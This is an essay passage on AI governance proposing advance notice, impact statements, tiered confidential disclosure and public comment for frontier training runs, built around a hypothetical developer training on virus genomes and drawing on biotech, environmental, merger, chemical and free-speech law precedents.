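The closest precedent for reviewing a training run may be an experiment with genetically engineered bacteria on potatoes. Some bacteria that live on leaves worsen frost damage by making a protein around which ice crystals form. At the University of California, Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos deleted the gene for the protein. They hoped the altered bacteria, called ice-minus, would crowd out the ordinary kind and protect crops from a few degrees of frost. To test this, they had to release the bacteria outdoors, which no approved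 experiment had yet done with an engineered microbe.

Biologists had worried for years about releasing genetically engineered organisms outdoors. In 1974, after scientists called for a pause on some genetic engineering, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. NIH's first guidelines, in 1976, banned outdoor releases, and NIH warned in the impact statement published with them that escaped organisms might multiply and spread. In 1978, NIH allowed its director to make exceptions to the ban, on the committee's advice and after public notice. The rules applied to any institution that took NIH money for this kind of research, while private companies could submit their experiments voluntarily.

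Lindow and Panopoulos applied on 17 September 1982. NIH published a notice five days later and received no comments. In October, committee members questioned the number of test sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall, then voted 7 to 5 in favour, with two abstentions. The director decided to wait. The researchers cut the test from six sites to one, and in April 1983 the committee approved it 19 to 0. The director gave final approval on 1 June.

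So far, review had taken less than nine months and had made the experiment smaller. In September, the activist Jeremy Rifkin and his Foundation on Economic Trends sued NIH for approving the test without an environmental assessment or impact statement. Peter Raven, who directed the Missouri Botanical Garden, supported the suit. According to EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment*, he pointed out that the committee lacked an ecologist. In May 1984, a week before the planned start, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped the test in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*.

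In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit decided the appeal mainly on how the committee had dealt with the spread of the bacteria. NIH had named this danger in its own impact statement, yet the committee's record had only one sentence about it, copied almost word for word from the researchers' application. According to that sentence, insects or wind might carry some bacteria away but few would survive, and nobody had considered what the survivors might do.

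The university argued that similar bacteria already existed in nature, but its own researchers had written that the engineered strain would be more stable and more competitive, which was why they made it. The judges also ruled that NIH could not simply say the effects were unknown, because uncertainty is one reason to write a full statement. They kept the ban on the Berkeley test until NIH wrote a proper assessment, but lifted the trial judge's ban on approving any other releases.

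The foundation hadn't responded when NIH asked for comments, and the judges disagreed about how much that mattered. The majority let it sue, saying that a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, wasn't meant to exclude people who hadn't read it. Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but thought the foundation should have spoken up earlier. He said the committee had already reconsidered once, after a close vote, and would probably have answered the foundation's objection too. He also warned that lawsuits like this one could cripple a promising science.

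MacKinnon seems right that an early comment could have saved a lot of time. But the majority was right that the committee had missed something important, and it was not excessive to ask NIH for a serious answer to one question about the first experiment of its kind.

### Five years for one potato field

The lawsuit was only one cause of the delay that followed. In *Testing The Future*, Baskin (1987), who watched the eventual tests, also blamed local opposition and federal agencies that hadn't decided how to regulate such releases. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that opponents of a test near Tulelake, California, argued in court that year that its long-term effects were unknown and that consumers might boycott local farmers.

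A private company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, had similar trouble with its own version, Frostban. The foundation challenged the company's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permit in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1986) and lost. But the company hadn't consulted officials in Monterey County, where it planned to test, and the county blocked the experiment. The EPA also fined the company $13,000 and suspended its permit over an unauthorised outdoor test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*.

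The company finally sprayed a strawberry patch on 24 April 1987, hours after vandals had uprooted most of the plants. Five days later Lindow planted his potatoes near Tulelake, more than four and a half years after he first applied. At the strawberry patch, an EPA crew ran about 60 air pumps to measure how far the bacteria drifted. Technicians collected samples over the next six weeks, and no problems appeared. When researchers took plants back to the laboratory, the treated ones survived temperatures several degrees colder than the untreated ones did.

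One safe test doesn't prove that the review was a waste of time. A congressional report had described such releases as having a low probability of doing great damage, and if that were true, a single test would be expected to go safely. But the strongest evidence about how the bacteria spread came from monitoring the experiment, which the review had delayed. A small first test with close monitoring, after a short assessment of what might go wrong, would probably have been better than either NIH's quick approval or the years of argument.

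The rules also encouraged people to work around them. While lawsuits delayed tests of their engineered bacteria, both Lindow and the company tested frost-fighting bacteria made with older methods, such as chemicals that cause random mutations. Baskin notes that those methods were less predictable than gene splicing but largely unregulated. Another company's workaround, killing its engineered bacteria before spraying them, was a real safety measure. Training rules could encourage similar workarounds if they covered one way of giving a model a dangerous ability but left out another.

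### Why an American court couldn't review the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner used NEPA to ask a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash particles together. They feared that it might create a small black hole or start a reaction that would destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that ran the collider, had published a safety review that found no basis for concern.

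In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding who was right, because she found that the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million, about 9% of a construction cost of at least $5.84 billion, and earlier courts had found that 10% was too little. The judge also considered how much control the United States had over the project. American officials could attend meetings of CERN's council but couldn't vote, and they had no say in how CERN ran the machine.

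By then the collider had run for nine days and broken down, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009). An appeal also failed. The judges found no "credible threat of harm" and again concluded that the US government didn't control the collider, according to *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*.

The physicists had much better arguments than the plaintiffs. But the court would have ruled the same way on funding and control even if the danger had been real, because whether NEPA applies depends on the government's part in a project, not on how much harm the project could do.

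### What a statement for Alder's run would contain

An impact statement for Alder would have to explain why the company wants the model at all, and why it wants the virus genomes in particular. It would also compare Alder's plan with realistic alternatives, including not training the model:

| Option | What the statement should examine |
|---|---|
| Train as planned | What the genomes are for, and how much they might help someone make a weapon |
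| Leave out viruses that infect people | How much less useful the model would be for vaccine research |
| Put the genomes in a separate, restricted model | Who could use it, and whether Alder could keep it secure |
| Delay until outsiders finish an uplift study on Alder's current model | How long that would take, and which results would change the plan |
| Don't train | Whether the current model is good enough, and whether a rival would train a similar one anyway |

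The genomes make up only 0.2% of the data, so leaving them out should hardly affect coding or mathematics. Their effect on biology is less obvious, but Alder could get some evidence before deciding by training two small models, identical except that one had no genomes in its data. With 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, each would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or about $17,000 of computing at $2 per chip-hour. The planned run is about 28,000 times larger. If the model trained on genomes did better on virology questions, that would be important evidence of their effect, but finding no difference might only mean that the models were too small to show one.

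The statement should cover accidents during training as well as misuse after release. Alder would describe what might happen if the model reached the internet, how the run might speed up AI research, and how much pollution its gas turbines would cause. For each harm it would give the evidence, the planned safeguards and what nobody yet knows.

NEPA also requires agencies to list any irreversible commitments of resources. This requirement suits AI well. Alder can delete a model it regrets training, as long as nobody has stolen or published the parameters. In its statement, Alder should therefore identify the steps it couldn't reverse, such as letting people download the model, and the evidence it would need before taking them.

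Timing the assessment would be difficult. The appeals court in the ice-minus case said agencies should assess an action's effects at the "point of commitment", when they can still change their minds. By 1 April, Alder has rented 100,000 chips and chosen its data. It could still remove the genomes, but it would be much less willing to cancel the run, so it would need to compare the larger alternatives before signing the rental contract.

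A full statement would also take too long. The 2024 median of 2.2 years is more than six times as long as Alder has the cluster, and the model would be out of date before training began. NEPA partly solves this problem by letting an agency write one broad statement for a whole programme, then shorter reviews for individual projects, an option the judges discussed in the ice-minus case. A government AI office could write a broad statement on the common dangers and safeguards of large training runs. Alder would then need only a short assessment of what was unusual about its own run, including the genomes. The broad statement would need regular updates because AI changes quickly. MacKinnon feared that a programme-wide statement for genetic engineering would give opponents another way to cause delay, and the same could happen here unless training could continue while officials updated the statement.

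### Who should write it

Alder knows the most about the plan but has a strong reason to play down the risks. Officials are more independent but would struggle to write a good assessment without the company's help. NEPA makes the agency responsible for the environmental impact statement, though since 2023 a project's sponsor may prepare it under the agency's supervision.

The same division would make sense for AI. Alder would write the draft, and officials or independent experts would check the claims that mattered most. They would have to do more than copy Alder's conclusions, the way the NIH committee copied its sentence about the spread of bacteria. The reviewers should include people who study the possible victims of a harm as well as people who build the technology. A virologist would be useful on Alder's panel for the same reason Raven wanted an ecologist on NIH's.

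The office should preferably not be one whose job is to promote AI. In the 1980s NIH both funded genetic engineering and decided which experiments could go ahead, and congressional researchers warned that these roles might conflict.

### Why NEPA wouldn't normally apply

Alder is a private company using its own money and rented chips, and it doesn't need the federal government's permission to train a model, so under present law its run isn't a federal action. Congress wrote a version of the funding and control test into NEPA in 2023. For data centres, an executive order from July 2025 weakens the trigger further. It directs agencies to presume that federal financial assistance doesn't bring a project under NEPA if it covers less than half the cost.

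A federal permit or land lease for Alder's data centre might still require a review, but the agency would study the building, its power supply and its water use. It probably wouldn't study what the model could do, especially after the railway decision. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 1983 that NEPA covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. A pathogen designed with Alder's model would change the environment, but many steps would separate the building permit from an outbreak.

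A law that required federal approval before training could bring training runs under NEPA, because each approval would be a federal decision. In the ice-minus case, the judges could stop a university's experiment because it needed NIH's approval. A law that required only notice wouldn't have the same effect, since officials would receive the filing without deciding anything. Congress would then have to require impact statements separately, and it could write that requirement to avoid NEPA's long deadlines and many lawsuits.

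### Impact statements for algorithms

Legal scholars have adapted the idea for software. In a 2017 article on predictive policing, Andrew Selbst proposed that police departments write "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting systems that forecast crime. The departments would compare the available systems, including how well each worked and whether it might discriminate, and let the public comment. The following year the AI Now Institute proposed a similar process for public agencies more generally.

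Canada's federal government adopted a simpler version in 2019. Before using software to make or help make decisions about people, a department answers a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and possible harms. The score puts the system into one of four levels, and higher levels require more safeguards, such as outside review and more human involvement. Departments must publish the results before using the system. The process is much faster than preparing a statement under NEPA, but officials score their own projects, and a questionnaire is less likely to uncover a harm that its authors didn't expect.

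Members of the U.S. Congress have repeatedly introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large companies assess automated systems used for important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. It hasn't passed.

All these schemes are easier to carry out than an assessment of Alder's run because they mostly concern systems with a known use. A welfare department can ask whether its software rejects eligible people. Alder's customers will find uses for its model that nobody has thought of, so Alder would need a second, fuller assessment once it had a model to test.

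### Gas turbines in Memphis

The public has already received a kind of accidental notice of some large training projects, because data centres need permits. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and began running gas turbines there before it had an air-pollution permit. It applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, later published aerial photographs showing 35. xAI and local officials said temporary turbines didn't need permits in their first year, but the law center disputed this.

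The county health department held a public hearing in April and approved the 15 turbines on 2 July. Residents could object to the pollution, and anyone following the process could learn roughly how much power xAI was adding and where. But the process gave poor notice of training. In the month xAI applied for the permit, Musk announced that pre-training of its Grok 3 model was complete, and the company released Grok 4 a week after the permit was approved. The hearing also did not cover what either model had learned.

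Permits for Alder's cluster in Ohio would have the same limits. If they disclosed the site's full power supply, a reader could estimate how many chips it had room for. If they covered only the turbines, the estimate would be too low, because Alder also takes power from the grid. One data centre can train several models in a year, so a reader might not be able to tell from the permits when the June run would start, and the virologist certainly couldn't learn about the genomes from them.

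## Deciding who may read the notice

Residents of Memphis could read about xAI's turbines because air-pollution permits are public documents. A law on training notices would need its own rule about who may read them. It could require full publication, confidential filing, or tiered disclosure, which combines the two. Under tiered disclosure, Alder would publish a summary and give the authority the complete file, and the authority could show parts of the file to vetted outsiders who agreed to keep them secret.

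The rule can also depend on time. In April, a rival might use Alder's exact finish date, but the date will be harmless once the model is on sale, so the authority could publish it then.

American regulators have decades of experience with confidential filings for mergers and with tiered ones for new chemicals.

### Merger filings stay secret

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They can't complete the deal until a waiting period after filing has expired (OpenJurist, *15 USC 18a*). The wait is typically 30 days, which officials use for a preliminary assessment, according to the FTC's *HSR Final Rule Supporting Statement* (2024). If officials still have concerns, they send a "second request" for more documents, which extends the wait.

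Most deals go through quickly. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the FTC's *FY 2025 HSR Annual Report*, and the National Law Review puts the number of second requests at 41, or about 2.1%. The year before, the waiting period ended without a preliminary investigation in 90.9% of cases, according to Mondaq's *HSR in Transition*.

The public sees none of the filings. Epstein Becker Green's *Confidentiality of HSR Submissions* quotes the statute's ban on making them public, which has exceptions for legal proceedings and for Congress. An archived version of the FTC's *Contact Information* page says that staff can't even tell callers whether a company has filed.

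This secrecy makes sense for mergers, because a leak could move share prices or wreck a negotiation. Merger officials also know they have to judge whether the deal would harm competition, and they can draw on specialist economists and interview the companies' customers. An AI office would have less idea what to ask. Under a merger-style rule, its officials would learn about Alder's virus genomes on 1 April, but they might not object unless one of them happened to think like the virologist.

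### Chemical companies claimed almost everything was confidential

The Toxic Substances Control Act, also from 1976, is closer to tiered disclosure. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The notice describes the chemical, its intended uses, how much the company plans to make, how workers might be exposed to it, and any health data the company has. The EPA publishes a short summary in the *Federal Register*. If the company claims the chemical's identity is confidential, the public gets a generic name instead.

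Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2005 that companies claimed some information was confidential in about 95% of these notices. The EPA told the auditors that it challenged only about 14 claims a year, and that companies withdrew nearly all of those. An earlier study for the EPA had found extensive problems with inappropriate claims. In 2010 the EPA's inspector general concluded that the agency's procedures were biased towards protecting companies' information.

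The withdrawals suggest that companies marked things confidential because they had nothing to lose by it. A company could make a claim in almost no time, but officials had to spend time challenging it. The withdrawals don't show that most claims were false, since the 14 were presumably the ones that looked weakest.

Since Congress changed the law in 2016, companies must justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and the claims expire after ten years unless a company renews them. The EPA must review nearly all claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the rest. Doctors and state officials can see confidential information under certain conditions. Congress also required the EPA to decide on each new chemical before production starts, which made the former waiting period much more like pre-approval.

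A rule for AI should copy the 2016 version. Alder would have to give a reason for each item it withheld, and officials would accept or reject the reason before the public summary appeared. With perhaps a few dozen notices a year, officials could check every claim. Each claim would expire when Alder released the model, or after a year if it had not, unless Alder showed that the information was still sensitive. Under a weaker rule in California's SB 53, a company that redacts its published documents must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

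McKernon and colleagues propose starting their model registry with much more secrecy. Only approved officials would see the entries, though the public could look up whether a developer had registered a particular model. For a planned run, even that lookup would reveal that the plan existed, which is more than the FTC tells the public about mergers. They favor secrecy partly because a private registry would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies. That might get a registry started sooner, but a notice is largely meant to invite public scrutiny.

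### Thieves and saboteurs

The most serious objection to publishing a notice is that criminals and hostile governments would read it. McKernon and colleagues point out that a registry might contain the location of computing hardware and the names of people with access to the model, which would help someone planning theft or sabotage. The results of capability tests could show an attacker how to misuse a model.

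An exact finish date would also help a thief decide when to strike, because a half-trained model's parameters are worth something but the finished model's are worth more. A detailed list of data sources would help somebody trying to poison the data.

Parts of the notice can still be public. The virologist doesn't need Alder's street address, the name of an engineer or the exact day training ends. An advance notice is also less dangerous in one respect than a report on a finished model, because it contains no test results and there is no model yet to attack. The genome entry is the hardest to judge. A would-be bioterrorist could use it to choose which model to try to steal, but outside biologists need it more than any other entry. Publishing the kind and quantity of genomes, without naming the viruses, seems a reasonable compromise.

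Confidential filing carries its own security risk, because an office that held the site, security measures and training schedule of every frontier run would be an attractive target. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. The most dangerous details should therefore stay at the company, where officials could inspect them without taking copies.

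### Trade secrets

xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data law makes the commercial objection in its strongest form. The law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data on or before the day they release a model. In the complaint, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It has since argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, as Popular AI reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

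That could be true of a list of sources, but it is much less likely to be true of broad categories. OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their summaries, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes them as general, especially OpenAI's. If the state accepts summaries like these, xAI will find it harder to argue that complying destroys its secrets. But such summaries may not help readers much. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model, Grok, was trained on one of their drawings. The summary might give a source and a range of dates to check, but no list of works.

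xAI also argues that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the owner's claim depends largely on whether it had good reason to expect secrecy when it gave the government the data. As Sokhansanj notes, AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, before the law existed, which helps xAI. A notice law that applied only to future runs would be easier to defend, because Alder would know the rule before it chose its data.

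### Rivals who can see how close they are

A public notice might also make competitors less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines this danger with a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

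Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It will overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without losing the race. If the teams are almost tied, Δ is close to zero, and so is the leader's safety level.

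If each team knows only its own capability, the best choice for both works out as s = c/(1 + e). If they don't know even that, it is s = μ/2e, up to the maximum of 1. For two fully hostile teams (e = 1) with μ = 2, the average chance of disaster is:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing about either team's capability | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

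Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, since people usually expect more information to make a race safer. But Alder already knows much about its own capability, so publication would mainly move companies from the second row to the third. That step can raise or lower the risk. If the teams are half as hostile (e = 0.5) and capability varies much less (μ = 0.5), the same equations give a 78% chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know both. A team that can see it is well ahead can give up some of its lead to improve safety.

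These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its safety level once and more safety always slows it down. Real companies release AI models every few months and can test each other's products, so they already know roughly who is ahead. A notice would add information about inputs and timing, some of which a company could give only approximately.

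In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied a more general race than earlier models had, and found that learning about rivals can reduce danger in some conditions and increase it in others. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled developers who could promise one another to act safely and punish anyone who broke the promise. The promises led to better outcomes across the short races they studied. Somebody has to notice a broken promise before anyone can punish it, and that is easier when the promise is public and dated.

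The race objection is a good reason to keep exact dates and capability forecasts out of the public version, since a rival could use them to judge how close it is. It gives little reason to hide safety commitments, because a rival that learns Alder has booked two weeks of biology testing might feel able to do the same.

### Competitors who might coordinate

Competition lawyers worry that companies will use published plans to compete less. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that ran their shared fare database. It alleged that the airlines were in effect negotiating prices, because an airline would announce a future price rise, see whether its rivals matched it, and then confirm or withdraw it. The defendants settled the case.

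AI companies could do something similar with training runs. For example, a company called Alder might write in its notice that it would delay its next model until the following year if a rival, Birch, did the same. Customers would get fewer new models and perhaps pay higher prices, and a court might treat the sentence as an invitation to collude.

Belfield thinks sharing sensitive information publicly or with governments shouldn't raise competition concerns, unlike sharing it privately with selected competitors. The airline case suggests this is a little too confident, because travel agents and the public could see many of those fares. But Belfield is right that a notice is safer than a private conversation, especially if officials decide what goes into it. They could limit the form to questions about Alder's own run and forbid statements about prices or what Alder would do if others slowed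 down. Security is different, because companies might want to compare their defences in detail. For that, Belfield suggests sharing no more than necessary, or going through a third party or the government.

Some coordination would be welcome, such as two companies both delaying a run because of the same danger. They would be wise to arrange such a delay through officials, under a law that allowed it, instead of signalling to each other in their notices.

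### When American law can force a company to speak

In the United States a mandatory public notice also has to satisfy the First Amendment, because the government would be requiring companies to say something. Courts apply one of three tests, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026):

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone says. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
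- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from a case called *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** is the easiest to pass. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

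The last test comes from a 1985 case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who told clients in a newspaper advertisement that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require lawyers to mention the costs.

For years, courts usually applied this test to factual disclosures by businesses. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that other disclosures are controversial too. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe cases in which courts struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk. These cases matter for AI because experts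 disagree about nearly every large risk it poses.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is more directly relevant. California had required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided that these reports weren't commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. The court objected that the reports forced companies to take positions on politically charged subjects, but suggested that the state could still make them disclose their *existing* policies.

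In another case that year, the same court blocked a California law that made online companies report to the state on how their products might harm children. California pointed out that the reports would be confidential, but the judges applied the First Amendment anyway because companies still had to write down opinions they might not hold. Keeping a filing confidential therefore doesn't remove the legal risk if companies have to give opinions in it.

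A waiting period raises a different issue because it delays what a company does instead of requiring the company to speak. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow an approval system with proper procedural safeguards.

### xAI's case against California

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court in Los Angeles, refused on 4 March 2026 to block AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit went ahead. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including who owns the datasets, how big they are and whether they contain personal information. Bernal reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*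 (2026). One example was a customer who wants to know whether a model learned from particular medical or scientific data, which is quite close to the virologist's question.

Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Bernal also said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" once both sides had produced more evidence.

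xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, filed a brief on the side of the law. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that laws requiring accurate information about commercial products should face a relaxed test. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused the case in the meantime, and companies still have to publish their summaries.

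The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the reasoning in the appeal could undermine transparency laws already in force as well as future ones.

Even if California wins, advance notice would be harder to defend than AB 2013. Bernal's argument depends on customers comparing products, and on 1 April Alder has no product to compare. If Alder trains a model only for its own researchers, the model may never have customers. A government could point to other interests, such as giving people time to prepare for a dangerous capability, but a judge might then decide that the notice isn't commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. Public notice would therefore be hardest to require for the runs that outsiders are least likely to learn about in any other way.

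### Sorting Alder's notice

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, connect disclosures to products where they can, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. The table applies that advice, and the security and commercial objections, to Alder. The last column gives a rough estimate of how vulnerable the public version of each item would be in an American court, compared with the others.

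| Item | Public from the start | Confidential file | Free-speech risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and responsible officer | Type of model; officer's job title | Contact details | Low |
| Dates | Start month; quarter in which training should end | Exact dates | Low |
| Computing power | "Between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP" | Exact figures for each stage | Low |
| Pre-training data | Broad categories; kind and quantity of hazardous data | Sources, contracts, exact mix | Low |
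| Expected capability and risk | Any risk threshold Alder's own assessment says the model may reach, and the safeguards it will use | Detailed forecasts, published at release | High |
| Monitoring | Subjects and frequency of tests | Test questions | Low |
| Cluster | State and energy source | Address, owner, number of chips | Low |
| Security | Whether an outside body has confirmed that it meets Alder's commitments | Security level; officials inspect the details on site | Low |
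| Testers | Organisations, access and time | Names of individuals | Low |
| Objectives and rewards | Types of task, including any in hacking or biology | Task sets and scoring rules | Low to medium |
| Network access | Yes or no, and the main limits | Technical design | Low |
| AI's role in development | A few headline figures | How Alder calculated them | Medium |
| Planned internal use | Starting month and main purposes | Particular projects | Medium |
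| Conditions for stopping | The conditions, and who can stop the run | Exact scores, if they would reveal the tests | Medium |

The notice has to be vague about the dates, computing power and number of chips together. Energy use is harder to keep vague, because Alder shouldn't be able to hide information from its neighbours that is already in an air-pollution permit.

Expected capability and risk is the item most vulnerable to legal challenge because Alder would have to give an opinion about a danger that experts dispute. The law could reduce that risk by requiring Alder to publish the conclusion of any assessment it has already made under its own safety policy, or to state that it hasn't made one. This is close to the disclosure of existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges seemed willing to accept. Requiring Alder to explain how its model might contribute to a pandemic, using categories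 the state chose, would be much riskier. The law should also allow a court to strike out one item and leave the others in force.

The virologist would get most of what she needs from the public column, including the entries on the genomes and the biological threshold. To see the list of viruses, she could apply to become a vetted reviewer. She would have to keep the list secret but could tell the authority what she thought of it.

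## Collecting public comments and answering them

The public summary gives the virologist enough detail to argue for her opinion about Alder's genomes, but the procedure determines whether anyone has to read or answer her argument. Since Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) in 1946, American agencies have had to follow a procedure called notice and comment when they make their own rules.

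### How an agency makes a rule

If the EPA wants to lower the limit on a pollutant from factories, it starts by publishing a proposal in the *Federal Register*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021), the notice must give the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the agency's legal authority, and either the proposed rule or a description of the issues.

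Under the APA, anyone may then send the agency "data, views, or arguments". The APA sets no minimum comment period, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days.

When the agency publishes the final rule, it has to respond to significant comments, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains. Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that, if true, would justify changing the rule. The agency can answer a thousand identical letters with one response, and it doesn't have to make the changes commenters request.

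The final rule may differ from the proposal, since otherwise commenting would be pointless. But it must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that people could have anticipated the change. In one case the Department of Agriculture proposed new limits on sugar in the food it provided to mothers and young children, but planned to keep flavoured milk. Some commenters objected to the milk, and the final rule removed it. Chocolate makers hadn't commented because the proposal gave them no reason to, and in 1985 an appeals court made the department take comments again. An agency that wants to go well beyond its proposal can publish a supplemental notice and hold a second round of comments, which the Department of Transportation (2024) covers in a memo on these cases.

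People harmed by the rule can sue. A judge can set the rule aside if the agency ignored an important objection or gave no sensible reason for its choice. The judge doesn't write a replacement, so the agency usually has to try again.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains that an agency can skip the proposal and the comments, such as in an emergency, if it has good cause to find them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed, with a peak during the COVID-19 pandemic. This isn't the rate for all rules, because interim final rules normally take effect before the agency has considered any comments.

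Agencies now have orders to use the exception for more than emergencies. In April 2025, President Trump told them to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without comment where the exception allowed it (The White House, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, 2025). The White House budget office followed with detailed guidance (National Law Review, *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, 2025). A critic in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that comment is legally "unnecessary" only for routine changes that hardly matter to anyone. Balla and Bunea, in *No Further Comment* (2026), accept that the comment process may need reform but think some current efforts threaten practices that support good government.

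A comment rule for training runs would also need an exception for urgent runs, and companies would try to use that exception too broadly. Alder could call every run urgent because a rival was also training. An official should therefore decide whether a run may skip comment and publish the reason.

### Three ways to apply this to Alder

All the duties described so far fall on government agencies. Alder's decision to train a model is a business decision, so if the company posted its plan, received 5,000 objections and deleted them unread, nobody could use the APA to stop the run. A legislature that wanted Alder to collect and answer public comments would have to pass a law requiring it.

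To follow the existing procedure most closely, an AI office would open a docket, a public file of documents and comments, for each run. The office would post Alder's summary, collect comments during April, and publish a response before training began.

This would give the virologist less to enforce than she might expect. Courts review agencies' final decisions, and an office that only collected comments wouldn't have made one. She could probably sue if the law required a docket and the office never opened it. If the law also required a written response, she could challenge the lack of one, but Alder's run could still go ahead unless the law made it wait. Under pre-approval, she could challenge the decision to approve the run. However, the APA treats permission for one company as a licence, not a rule, so Congress would have to expressly require public comment.

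The office could instead take comment once, on general standards, and afterwards only receive notices. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft reporting rule took this approach. The public could comment on the rule in an open docket, but the reports submitted under it would be confidential. Because the standards would be a rule, courts could enforce the APA in full against the office. The office could also penalise a developer that broke the standards.

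But the virologist would have to make her case before she had heard of Alder. She might ask for a standard requiring any developer to test the effect of dangerous genomes on small models first. If nobody thought of genomes while the docket was open, she would have to petition the office to reopen the rule.

A third possibility is for Alder to collect the comments itself and publish answers. It knows the plan best and could change it immediately. If Alder did this voluntarily, enforcement would be weak. The Federal Trade Commission acts against companies that deceive consumers, so it might object if Alder promised to answer comments and then didn't. A statute could let an attorney general fine a company that published no answers, but it would be much harder to punish a useless answer, such as "We have considered this point and remain comfortable with our approach."

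Forcing Alder to defend its opinion about a disputed danger would also raise problems under the free-speech cases on compelled reports. It would be safer to require the company to publish the comments it received and state whether each significant comment changed the plan. Someone other than Alder should decide which comments are significant.

### Who comments, and whether it matters

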